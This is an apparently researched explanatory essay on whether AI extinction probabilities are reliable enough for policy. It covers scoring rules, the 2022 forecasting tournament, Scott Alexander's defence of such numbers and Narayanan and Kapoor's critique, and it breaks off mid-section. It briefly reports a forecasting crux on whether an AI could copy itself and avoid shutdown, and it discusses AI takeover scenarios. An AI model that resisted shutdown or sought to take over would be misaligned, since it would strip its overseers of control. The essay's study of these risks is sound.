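# Replies to the 2024 argument that AI extinction probabilities are too unreliable for policy

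## Probabilities for events that happen only once

An AI extinction probability, or p(doom), is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. One person may mean the death of every human by 2100 and another a collapse of civilisation at any date, so an estimate is hard to interpret unless the person giving it specifies both the event and the time span. These estimates are part of the study of existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

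On 26 July 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on estimates of these probabilities. Forecasters, bloggers and other critics replied. People also cite against the essay at least one well-known defence of such estimates that was written before it. Much of the exchange relies on a few ideas about probability and on data from one 2022 forecasting tournament.

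### Two meanings of a probability

Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, 30 of them red. If someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, thousands of times, about 30% of the draws will be red. That long-run share is the frequentist probability of red.

Unlike a draw from an urn, a crewed landing on Mars by 2050 cannot be repeated thousands of times to count how often it happens. A person can still put the chance at 30%, but that number is a subjective probability, or credence, which is a measure from 0 to 1 of how strongly they expect the landing given what they know. If their credence is 30%, they should not care whether a prize depends on the landing or on drawing a red ball from an urn in which 30% of the balls are red, leaving aside the long wait. If they prefer to bet on the landing, their credence is higher than 30%. Two people with different information can hold different credences without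 either having made a mistake in arithmetic.

The Mars question has no probability on a strict frequentist view, but most people who forecast one-off events take a starting frequency from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and adjust from there. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, a car insurer estimates a driver's accident risk from the records of other drivers in the same city, then narrows the class by age or type of car. The choice of class is partly a judgement even here, though they suggest that a different choice might move the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice matters more for political events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom they quote, considered whether Greece would leave the euro, which no country had ever done, and listed several classes that might contain such an exit: failed negotiations, states withdrawing from international agreements, and forced currency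 conversions. Each could supply a different starting frequency, and forecasters could not use the history of the euro to choose between them.

### Grading a forecast

Even if credences are personal, some can be better than others, partly because they are better calibrated. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance, about 20% happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

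Scoring rules also reward forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast once the outcome is known. For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the stated probability that the event happens, and let *o* be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Then:

- Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²
- Logarithmic score = −ln(*p*) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not

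Written this way, lower is better for both. A forecast of 70% earns the following:

| Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | −ln(0.7) ≈ 0.36 |
| The event does not happen | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 | −ln(0.3) ≈ 1.20 |

Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of about 0.69 whatever happens. A forecaster who says 70% does better than that if the event happens and worse if it doesn't. One result is therefore very weak evidence of skill, so evaluators average scores over many questions.

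Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster's true credence is *q* and they announce *p*, their expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on *p*, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so any other announcement worsens the expected score. The two rules differ in how heavily they penalise false certainty. A forecaster who says 0% and sees the event happen gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. The logarithmic penalty is infinite, so the forecaster's average stays infinite however good their later forecasts are.

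Neither formula can be used to score a forecast until the outcome is known. For a forecast about human extinction by 2100, that could take most of a century, and if extinction happens, no one will be alive to score it.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, tried to work around that difficulty in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Karger described the project's origins in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024). People were widely citing a table of personal risk estimates that the philosopher Toby Ord had recently published in *The Precipice*, but Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what many experts thought about all these risks together.

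The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts. (Published accounts disagree about which number belongs to which group. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives the reverse in the introduction, but the table of results there counts answers from 88 superforecasters, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part.)

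Superforecasters are people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, in which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of online volunteers to answer questions set by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers graded the forecasts with Brier scores and selected the top 2% of volunteers each year. The questions were mostly about world affairs and resolved within a year or two.

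The experts are harder to characterise. The organisers wrote to laboratories, companies and think tanks, and asked their own contacts to spread the invitation. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which of them counted as experts in AI, biological risk, nuclear war or climate change. Karger calls the result a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That could have raised the experts' risk estimates. Karger also mentions that the most worried experts may have thought their time better spent reducing the risks than forecasting them, which could have lowered the estimates.

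Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, gives a clear outside account of the procedure. Participants first submitted forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate online teams, where they discussed the questions and could revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate and revision. Finally, everyone saw the other teams' forecasts and reasoning and could revise once more. Throughout, participants gave written reasons for their numbers. Clancy regards the results as the best set of forecasts of their kind. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite lesson from the exercise, but they also call it the most elaborate and well-executed of its type.

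The organisers paid for persuasion by giving cash to the participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. They also set aside money to reward accuracy on short-range questions, to be paid after 2024 and 2030. For longer-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's estimates. Each participant gave their own probability of, for example, extinction from AI by 2100, and then predicted the superforecasters' answer and the experts' answer. Rewards depended on those two predictions. The probabilities usually quoted from the tournament are the participants' own beliefs, for which, Karger says, they had no direct financial incentive.

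The idea behind the method is that a forecaster's best strategy is to work out the right answer if they expect the others to try hard to find it and have no other clue to what the others will write. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this assumes that more effort brings people closer to the truth and that forecasters have no easier way to guess one another's answers. The choice of group also matters. Karger says that a sensible person asked to predict a random passer-by's view on a hard question might just answer 50%.

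An experiment by Karger and colleagues gives some support for paying forecasters to predict what superforecasters would say. They divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and asked them questions whose answers would soon be known. One group had no incentive, one earned money for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, and one earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group. Hadshar acknowledges that it is unknown whether the result carries over to questions about 2100.

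### What the participants estimated

The table gives the median answers on AI at the close of the tournament. "Catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any fall in the population to below 5,000. The experts are only those who specialised in AI, with 30 answering on catastrophe and 29 on extinction.

| AI causes, by | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: AI experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: AI experts |
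|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

Participants stopped updating these forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Institute has since scored their forecasts on 38 near-term questions.

The two numbers that recur in the later dispute are the medians for extinction by 2100, 3% and 0.38%. They hide a good deal of disagreement inside each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more, so the middle half alone spans a factor of nearly fifty. Among the superforecasters the upper quartile was 1% and the lower quartile was too close to zero to make out on the report's graph. At least a quarter of the AI experts, then, were less worried than the typical superforecaster. (The figures of 6% and 1%, which also circulate, are the medians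 for extinction by 2100 from all causes together.)

The two groups gave almost identical probabilities, about 0.004%, for extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. Karger takes this to show that the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. The result also fits the earlier point about reference classes, since the geological record gives both groups a frequency to start from and nothing similar exists for AI.

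Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risks. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score and 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters. This is weak evidence, partly because the expert group contained only five people. The superforecasters also scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting each other, which may only reflect that they are a small community whose members have discussed these questions for years. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

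A side experiment gives more cause for concern about the numbers themselves. The Institute put the same questions to several hundred members of the public. Their median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the medians of the experts and superforecasters in the tournament. The Institute then showed them eight or ten known probabilities of rare events and asked again, and the median fell to one in 30 million. Some of that drop is probably anchoring, because when the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024, nobody had yet tried this on the experts or superforecasters. Their answers may well change less, because they have more practice with small probabilities or firmer views to begin with, but nobody knows how much less.

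### Why so few minds changed

The organisers had hoped that months of paid argument would bring the experts and superforecasters closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, published in July 2023, reported that few people had changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The experts' median probability of AI extinction by 2100 did fall from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times as high. Karger hesitates to attribute even this change to persuasion, since news during those months could have had the same effect. Dropout also makes any measure of changing opinion unreliable. One reader of the full report put the rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

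Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in the peer-reviewed *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence methodically. It is less puzzling, they argue, if people look for confirmation of what they already think, and do so more freely when events are less likely to embarrass them. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

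A simpler explanation would be that people with dozens of questions to answer never examined this one thoroughly. The Institute tested that in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. This time the event was existential catastrophe by 2100, which includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median probability fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

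According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, each side could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. The two sides also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The researchers also looked for "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would shift people's views. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. By the participants' estimates, learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

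Much of the remaining disagreement came from longer-range expectations and from differences in worldview that had little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived, and they gave such arguments more weight. When the forecasts covered a thousand years and included other severe harms from AI, the medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned participants. Many sceptics considered even their own figures for this century worryingly high, and one thought a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

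## Scott Alexander's defence of such probabilities, spring 2024

The blogger Scott Alexander defended giving probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The post appeared about four months before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, so it cannot be a reply to them, and they say they largely agree with it. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast released a reading of it on 5 April 2024, after a reading of a post dated 11 March, so Alexander probably published it between those two dates.

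Alexander opens wearily, because he keeps having to argue about whether events such as a Biden victory in 2024, a Mars landing before 2050 or the destruction of humanity by AI this century can have a probability. People on social media had taken up the question again, and some claimed that people use probability "as a substitute for reasoning". Alexander doesn't name anyone who said this. The dispute was at least a few months old by then. On 1 January, King (2024) had called for an end to the term "p(doom)" in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people have worried about AI for many years. The first comment under the post was about how to argue on Twitter with "e/acc", a movement that wants AI to develop faster.

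The objection Alexander sets out to answer is the frequentist one: anyone can check the chance of drawing a white ball from an urn, but nobody can do that for a landing on Mars. A person who put the chance of a landing at 45.11782% would sound ridiculous, and it isn't obvious why 45% is any better. Alexander gives five arguments in response. (Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani attacked all five that June in a podcast episode, Increments' *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024).)

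### Percentages and words

Alexander first argues that percentages communicate likelihood more precisely than words. He imagines that space agencies hire a team to find out whether people can reach Mars by 2050, and that its leader reports that they probably can't. Nobody would object, even though the team has no long run of Mars missions to count. But the agencies will want to know how unlikely it is. "Very unlikely" describes reaching either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, though Pluto would take a great deal of luck and Andromeda would take new physics. The team could invent more phrases and explain each one, or it could use percentages. "Unlikely" covers both a 5% chance and a 25% chance, and an agency might well plan differently for each.

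This works as well for AI as it does for Mars, though there is some trouble with very low probabilities. Alexander has in mind whole-number percentages, which give a speaker about a hundred options, but much of the disagreement about AI is over probabilities below 1%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 would round to zero. Forecasters can add decimals, but the members of the public whose estimates dropped from 2% to one in 30 million after they saw a few examples of rare events were evidently not very confident with numbers that small.

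A percentage is also no clearer than the event it refers to. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* discusses the complaints of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. One commenter points out that "doom" can mean an AI takeover, human extinction, extinction because of a takeover, or the loss of everything valuable in the future, and expects these to have quite different probabilities. The post's author would at least separate the risk from building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the risk all things considered. The author also recommends that people without a well-calibrated point estimate give a range, because words like "probably" mean different things to different people. These points are compatible with Alexander's argument because they are advice on using numbers carefully.

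Alexander also expects the complaint that percentages are falsely precise. He replies that people who use probabilities are often well calibrated, and that even the last digit of a superforecaster's estimate contains information, because events given 23% happen closer to 23% of the time than 20%. This part of the argument depends on track records, which superforecasters earned mostly on short-range questions about world affairs. Those records are a good reason to take the 3 in "23%" seriously in a forecast about an election, but they don't show that any digit in an extinction estimate deserves the same trust.

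### Three coins

Critics often ask how anyone can put a number on something so poorly understood. Alexander thinks they have mistaken what a probability is, and asks for the chance of heads in three cases:

- a coin known to be fair
- a coin that is probably biased, though nobody knows towards which side
- some unknown process, perhaps a die or a presidential election, whose outcomes Alexander has sorted into two groups and arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails"

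The answer is 50% each time, although the guesser knows a lot about the first case and almost nothing about the third. Alexander concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much information is behind it. Ordinary language works the same way. Alexander would answer "no" if asked whether vaccines cause autism or whether drinking monkey blood does, although the first answer is based on dozens of excellent studies and the second on nobody ever having suggested such a thing. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask about that separately.

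The statistician William Briggs, who responded to Alexander in *Probability Is Not Frequentist, Nor Math, Nor Real, Nor Subjective*, agrees on this point and gives a similar example. One analyst studies county polls, demographic trends and local economies and concludes that Biden's chance is 1/2. Another knows only that two men are running and one must win, and also says 1/2. But Briggs takes the idea further than Alexander. If a probability is always relative to the evidence someone chooses to use, then no event has a probability of its own, and two people who start from different evidence can both be right.

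The three coins do show that one number can go with very different amounts of knowledge, but that difference can affect later bets. Suppose each of the first two coins, which both start with a 50% chance of heads, is tossed ten times and lands heads every time. The chance of heads on the next toss is still 50% for the coin known to be fair. For the other coin, someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely should use Laplace's rule of succession, which gives (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* heads in *n* tosses. That comes to 11/12, or about 92%, so the two coins now call for very different bets.

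Alexander objects to "meta-probabilities", or probabilities about what the right probability is, and says they aren't well defined outside certain toy situations. A coin of unknown bias is one of those situations, but its difference from a fair coin also matters in practice. A government that could either act now or spend a year on research would learn nothing from studying a fair coin and a great deal from studying one of unknown bias. To choose sensibly, it needs to know which kind of 50% it has. Alexander's advice to ask works well in conversation, but not for an official who has only a table of medians.

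### The forecasters' 17%

Samotsvety is a team of forecasters who win competitions, make money on prediction markets and advise businesses. Alexander supposes that they give President Biden a 17% chance of being impeached, and he says what makes that number special. It is well calibrated. Prediction markets, experts and other superforecasters would independently arrive at a similar number. It changes with the news by amounts most people find reasonable. An oil trader who relied on it would do better over the long run than one who guessed or who always added five percentage points to it.

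If a critic accepts all this but still denies that 17% is the chance of impeachment, Alexander offers to call the number the "shmrobability", provided that everyone still treats it exactly like a probability, so that the disagreement would be only about a word.

This is a very good argument against people who think that one-off events cannot have probabilities. Biden's impeachment is as unrepeatable as a first landing on Mars, but forecasting can be repeated. Evaluators can collect hundreds of unrelated events that Samotsvety rated at 17% and count how many happened.

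The argument needs that collection, though, and it often has to be large. Alexander says that rounding 17% to 20% would make the number worse. If 17% is right, rounding worsens the expected Brier score by (0.20 − 0.17)², or 0.0009. An evaluator would need about 2,500 independent questions of this kind before the average difference reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Flipping the forecast to 83% would worsen the expected score by 0.66², or about 0.44, which would show up after a handful of questions. An evaluator can therefore use a forecaster's record to detect large errors on ordinary questions fairly quickly, but small ones only slowly.

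For extinction from AI, none of the special properties is available in the same way:

- Nobody can check calibration on extinctions, because there are no past human extinctions to count.
- Independent estimates don't converge. In Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the comparison is with a roomful of cardiologists who look at the same scans and give anything from 0.1% to 99% for the chance of heart failure. AI researchers' estimates of p(doom) run from 0% to 99% and beyond. The extremes alone prove little, since one stubborn person at each end could produce them. The spread in the middle is harder to dismiss: in the 2022 tournament, even the middle half of the AI experts differed by a factor of nearly fifty.
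- People can agree that some piece of news should raise or lower the risk and still remain far apart, as the sceptics and the concerned participants expected to in the Forecasting Research Institute's later project.
- The oil trader makes many bets, so good and bad luck tend to even out. A civilisation gets no such series of attempts at surviving AI.

After making his case with Samotsvety's numbers, Alexander gives three "shmrobabilities" in one sentence: 17% for Biden's impeachment, 66% for a Mars landing before 2050, and 20% for AI destroying all humans before 2100. He wants readers to treat all three as probability estimates, which is fair if he means only that each is somebody's credence. But the sentence can easily suggest that the 20% has the properties listed for the 17%, and his argument doesn't establish that.

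### "A substitute for reasoning"

Alexander answers the charge on social media that people give probabilities to avoid thinking by saying that a probability is the result of reasoning. That reasoning may take hundreds of hours and several models, or it may amount to "I don't know, seems unlikely, maybe 1%". Nobody would accuse someone who only said "seems unlikely" of avoiding thought, and adding "1%" doesn't claim any more evidence. Formal models still require judgement, because there is usually more than one and a person has to decide informally how far to trust each.

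Alexander quotes the charge without its author or context, so the critic may have meant either that people produce these numbers without any reasoning or that they use them to avoid engaging with someone else's reasoning. The reply above deals with the first complaint. For the second, Alexander turns to Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who has put the probability of a global catastrophe from AI at 20%. Some people get angry when they present a long argument that the risk is small and someone responds with Bengio's number. Alexander compares that response to answering a long argument against global warming by saying that climatologists believe in it. Such a response points people to arguments that have convinced those who know the subject, and anyone who wants those arguments can read them.

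The comparison with climate science makes expert opinion on AI risk look a little more settled than it is. Climatologists overwhelmingly agree that the planet is warming, so citing their view is enough. A sceptic who hears Bengio's 20% can cite the superforecasters' 0.38% in reply, and neither person learns why the other's source believes its figure unless they look at the reasons.

Quoting Bengio's 20% estimate alone also leaves out much of what Bengio said. *P(Doom)*, a prediction-market page on Bengio's next public estimate, quotes the original remark from July 2023, which was about AI turning out "catastrophic" and did not mention extinction. Bengio had combined several inputs, including a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity. If the second assumes the first, their product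 is more than 25%, so Bengio must also have allowed for something that lowers the risk. The 20% was clearly the output of reasoning, as Alexander says, and a critic would gain much more by disputing the inputs.

Some people who take the risk very seriously see little value in quoting a probability of extinction. In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky complains that people who give the same figure may have very different ideas of what will happen, that most of them have no training in calibration, and that the figure now works socially like an astrological sign. He also wants any estimate to depend on what people do about the risk. He thinks a better question is what minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

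Several commenters found that question no easier to answer. One asked whose policy it would be, and why a single policy would be enough. Another noted that any real policy leaves some probability of extinction, so answering the question still requires estimating that probability. A commenter who thinks constantly about how to prevent an AI takeover relies on estimates for particular circumstances, such as the risk if a responsible company has a three-year lead, and thought it would be "crazy" never to give an overall figure.

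*In partial defence of p(doom)* offers a compromise. Two people who already know the arguments should discuss how the world might survive, since p(doom) adds little to their conversation. But most people have never heard the arguments and don't know how worried researchers are, so an honest answer to "how likely is it?" gives them a reason to start paying attention. This is close to Alexander's idea of a pointer, and it's probably the best use of a probability given on its own.

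### What follows from knowing nothing

Alexander's fifth argument answers the objection that AI is a special case because people know very little about future AI, whereas they know roughly how rockets work, who controls Congress and what sort of man Biden is. He accepts the contrast and says that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about Mars or impeachment. People hold those more lightly than a forecast of rain tomorrow, and that forecast more lightly than the odds on a coin. But he still thinks a probability is the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

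Alexander adds that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. This relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that a person with no reason to favour any of several possibilities should give them all equal probability, so two possibilities get one half each.

Assigning equal probability to every possibility gives different results depending on how the possibilities are listed. With only "AI destroys humanity" and "AI does not destroy humanity" on the list, extinction gets one half. It gets one third if the options are that AI destroys humanity, that AI takes control and leaves people alive, or that neither happens. Splitting "neither" into a world with advanced AI and a world without it lowers the figure to one quarter, and splitting extinction by its method would raise it again. A person who knows nothing has no grounds for preferring one list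 to another, so ignorance alone doesn't justify any particular number.

Applying the 50% rule to several questions at once produces contradictions. If ignorance means giving a 50% chance to extinction by 2050 and also to extinction by 2100, the chance of extinction between those dates must be zero, which is a confident belief that ignorance can't justify. The rule also fails for three separate possibilities: that humanity dies out this century mainly because of AI, an engineered disease or nuclear war. A person equally ignorant about all three would give each 50%, for a total of 150%, but the total can't exceed 100% because the outcomes exclude one another.

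A forecaster might also answer 50% to limit their worst possible score. That answer guarantees a Brier score of 0.25, whereas any other risks a higher one. But this is hedging, and it too depends on how the organisers set the question. If they ask about three outcomes and score all three answers together in the same way, the safest forecast is one third for each.

The three coins may make 50% look more natural than it is. In the third case, let *p* be the chance that the unknown process produces a particular one of its two groups of outcomes. Alexander chose the labels arbitrarily, so for the guesser that group is as likely to be "heads" as "tails". The probability of heads is therefore ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which equals ½ whatever *p* is. The guesser reaches 50% by knowing that Alexander assigned the labels arbitrarily. Nobody assigned the labels "humanity survives" and "humanity dies" that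 way, so the same reasoning does not apply to AI.

Alexander's answer avoids most of this. He argues that people who find 50% absurd do so because they already know a good deal. They know that most technologies haven't destroyed the world and that the world has survived for an extremely long time, and both facts should make anyone start from a low probability. They also know that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so they can't just count past inventions and treat AI as a typical one. Each person has to weigh such facts and arrive at a probability.

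That seems right as a description of how people form these estimates. It also makes the 50% claim unnecessary, since nobody is in the position the claim describes. But people who reason from what they know face the familiar difficulty of choosing a reference class. Starting from the history of inventions gives an initial estimate near zero, while starting from the fate of other large mammals, as the Institute's concerned participants did, gives a much higher one. Both sides know the facts Alexander mentions, and their estimates still end up hundreds of times apart.

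Alexander also concludes only that people who arrive at a specific probability may as well state it, and some people don't arrive at one. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher quoted in the LessWrong post on Yudkowsky's complaints, declined to give an interviewer a figure because he wasn't confident in it. He added that people who routinely ask for quick estimates make them seem more important than they are. If Alexander's argument is right, Nanda may state a number and has a decent reason to try, but it doesn't follow that he must have had a number to state.

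Alexander's figure of 20% by 2100 is about seven times the AI experts' median in the 2022 tournament and more than fifty times the superforecasters'. More than three quarters of those AI experts gave a lower number. In the essay, Alexander doesn't show how he derived his figure or discuss how much weight a government should give to an opinion held so lightly.

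## The July 2024 argument against using the numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether any estimate of extinction from AI is well enough supported for a government to act on. They don't deny that a one-off event can have a probability, so Alexander's defence doesn't address most of their argument. They published the essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, as the first in a series on how policymakers should approach the risk. Ezra Karger, who helped organise the 2022 tournament, gave them feedback on a draft.

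The argument is informal, but it can be stated as eight premises and a conclusion. The words in brackets show what kind of claim each premise is.

1. A government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons that reasonable people cannot reject. If it acts on a probability, the forecaster must therefore be able to justify the number. (Political philosophy)
2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: from past cases, from a theory of how the event would come about, or from personal judgement backed by a good forecasting record. (Theory of knowledge)
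3. No past cases are similar enough to extinction from AI. (Empirical)
4. No theory of extinction from AI is reliable enough to yield a probability. (Empirical)
5. Personal judgements of the risk differ by a factor of 100 or more and rest on speculation. (Empirical)
6. Nobody's forecasting record can show whose judgement to trust. (Partly empirical, partly mathematical)
7. There are several reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high. (Empirical)
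8. Officials who put the estimates into a cost-benefit calculation will get drastic policies out of it. (Arithmetic, plus assumptions about value)

Conclusion: governments should not base policy on these estimates.

The first six premises are enough for the conclusion, and the last two explain why relying on bad estimates would be dangerous. The conclusion depends most on the premise about legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their argument as empirical, and most of it is, but weak evidence alone shows only that officials should handle a number with caution. They need the duty to justify restrictions to conclude that officials should leave the number out. The rest of the argument works by elimination, so it fails if even one of the three methods can support a usable estimate.

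### What a government owes the people it restricts

If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would believe them without seeing their evidence. They think people forget to ask for evidence when the subject is AI. Most probabilities people see come from a sound method, so a number seems more credible than a verbal opinion even when it is only a guess.

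An official who restricts what people may do because of a forecaster's probability has to be able to explain that probability to them, and only the forecaster can supply the explanation. In private life, a guess may do no harm. Someone who publishes odds on the Kentucky Derby owes nobody an explanation because readers can ignore the odds, but people can't ignore a law. The explanation matters more when a policy is expensive and burdens some people much more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a restriction on open releases, in which a developer lets anyone download a model and run it. The people and companies who would benefit from open models would have to give them up because of a speculative future risk.

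Political philosophers call this principle public reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, defenders of public reason often argue that coercing people for reasons they could not reasonably accept treats them as mere means. The encyclopedia's *Public Justification* gives a formal version, in which a coercive law is justified exactly when every member of the public has a sufficient reason to endorse it. The reasons may differ from person to person. One stubborn objector cannot veto a law, because theorists consider what people would have reason to accept if they were somewhat better informed and more rational.

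Better information doesn't always produce agreement, though. John Rawls, the most influential modern defender of public reason, listed complex and conflicting evidence among the causes of disagreement between reasonable people. The 2022 tournament looks like an example, since informed participants argued for months and still disagreed widely. Rawls also wanted citizens to rely on science only where it isn't controversial, a restriction that *To hedge or not to hedge* disputes. But he applied public reason only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. A rule about releasing AI models might well count as ordinary legislation, so Narayanan and Kapoor probably need a broader principle. Charles Larmore's, for example, covers coercion in general, though philosophers have objections to it as well.

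Narayanan and Kapoor also thank the philosopher Seth Lazar for feedback on the paper behind the series. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) argues that the power people exercise through secret or inscrutable computer systems is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that it is. A restriction based on an unexplained probability would have a similar problem, because the public could not tell whether the restriction was warranted.

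Narayanan and Kapoor accept that all three ways of justifying a probability start from assumptions about the world that nobody can prove. Their standard, which is weaker than proof, is that the forecaster and the sceptic share those assumptions and the sceptic can see how the number follows from them.

### Past cases

Narayanan and Kapoor place events on a scale by how much can be learned about them from past cases. Coin tosses are at one end, followed by car accidents and, further along, political upheavals. Tetlock argues that even the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring belong to usable reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for the sake of argument, but they place extinction from AI much further along the scale.

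People have tried several reference classes for the risk of extinction from AI: the extinction of animal species for human extinction, the industrial revolution for economic transformation by AI, and accidents with mass deaths for global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) or lose control of it, which are the two main things a forecaster needs to know.

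That seems right about the classes they list, but they also say that AI differs from other events only in degree. If so, past cases must become too dissimilar at some point, and they don't say where. They say only that AI is different enough that a probability estimate lacks the justification legitimate policy requires. Someone who would accept a weaker justification could agree with everything they say about the history and still start from a rough frequency.

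A calculation about terrorism shows how little even plentiful data can help. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal uses a dataset of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. Attacks become rarer as the death toll rises, following a curve called a power law. Extending that curve to a death toll equal to the whole human population gives a chance of about three in a billion that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years.

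The blogger advises readers not to take that figure seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the line on the graph bent very slightly downwards, the answer could be a thousand or more times lower. The slope also changed a good deal over the 50 years. For AI there are far fewer deaths to plot, and they would involve today's systems, while the worry is about future ones.

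### A theory of the event

A reliable model of how something works can provide a probability without many past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with *The Adventure of the Six Napoleons*, in which Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. Holmes has worked out that the suspect is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. In the story, the suspect is otherwise entirely predictable, so the only uncertainty is which bust contains the jewel.

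Their real example is an asteroid impact, which they consider an exception among existential risks. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. From this they infer how often very large asteroids hit, although nobody has recorded such an impact. Scientists also use data from nuclear tests and some assumptions from physics to calculate how much energy an impact would need to raise enough dust to darken the sky for a long period and ruin agriculture worldwide.

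Like the terrorism calculation, the asteroid calculation extends a curve from small events to enormous ones, but asteroids are a purely physical system, whereas attacks depend on what people decide to do. Yet titotal points out that although scientists can estimate the chance that a dinosaur-killing asteroid will be on course for Earth, they have no reliable way to estimate the chance that people will deflect it.

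With AI, nearly everything depends on people, because the unknowns are technological progress and how societies govern it. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss one kind of model used to predict how much computation human-level AI would need. People who build such models assume that the AI would need about as many computations as a human brain, and then make further assumptions about how many the brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor find these assumptions much shakier than those about asteroids. Even if the assumptions were sound, the model would help predict when powerful AI might arrive, but not whether people could control it.

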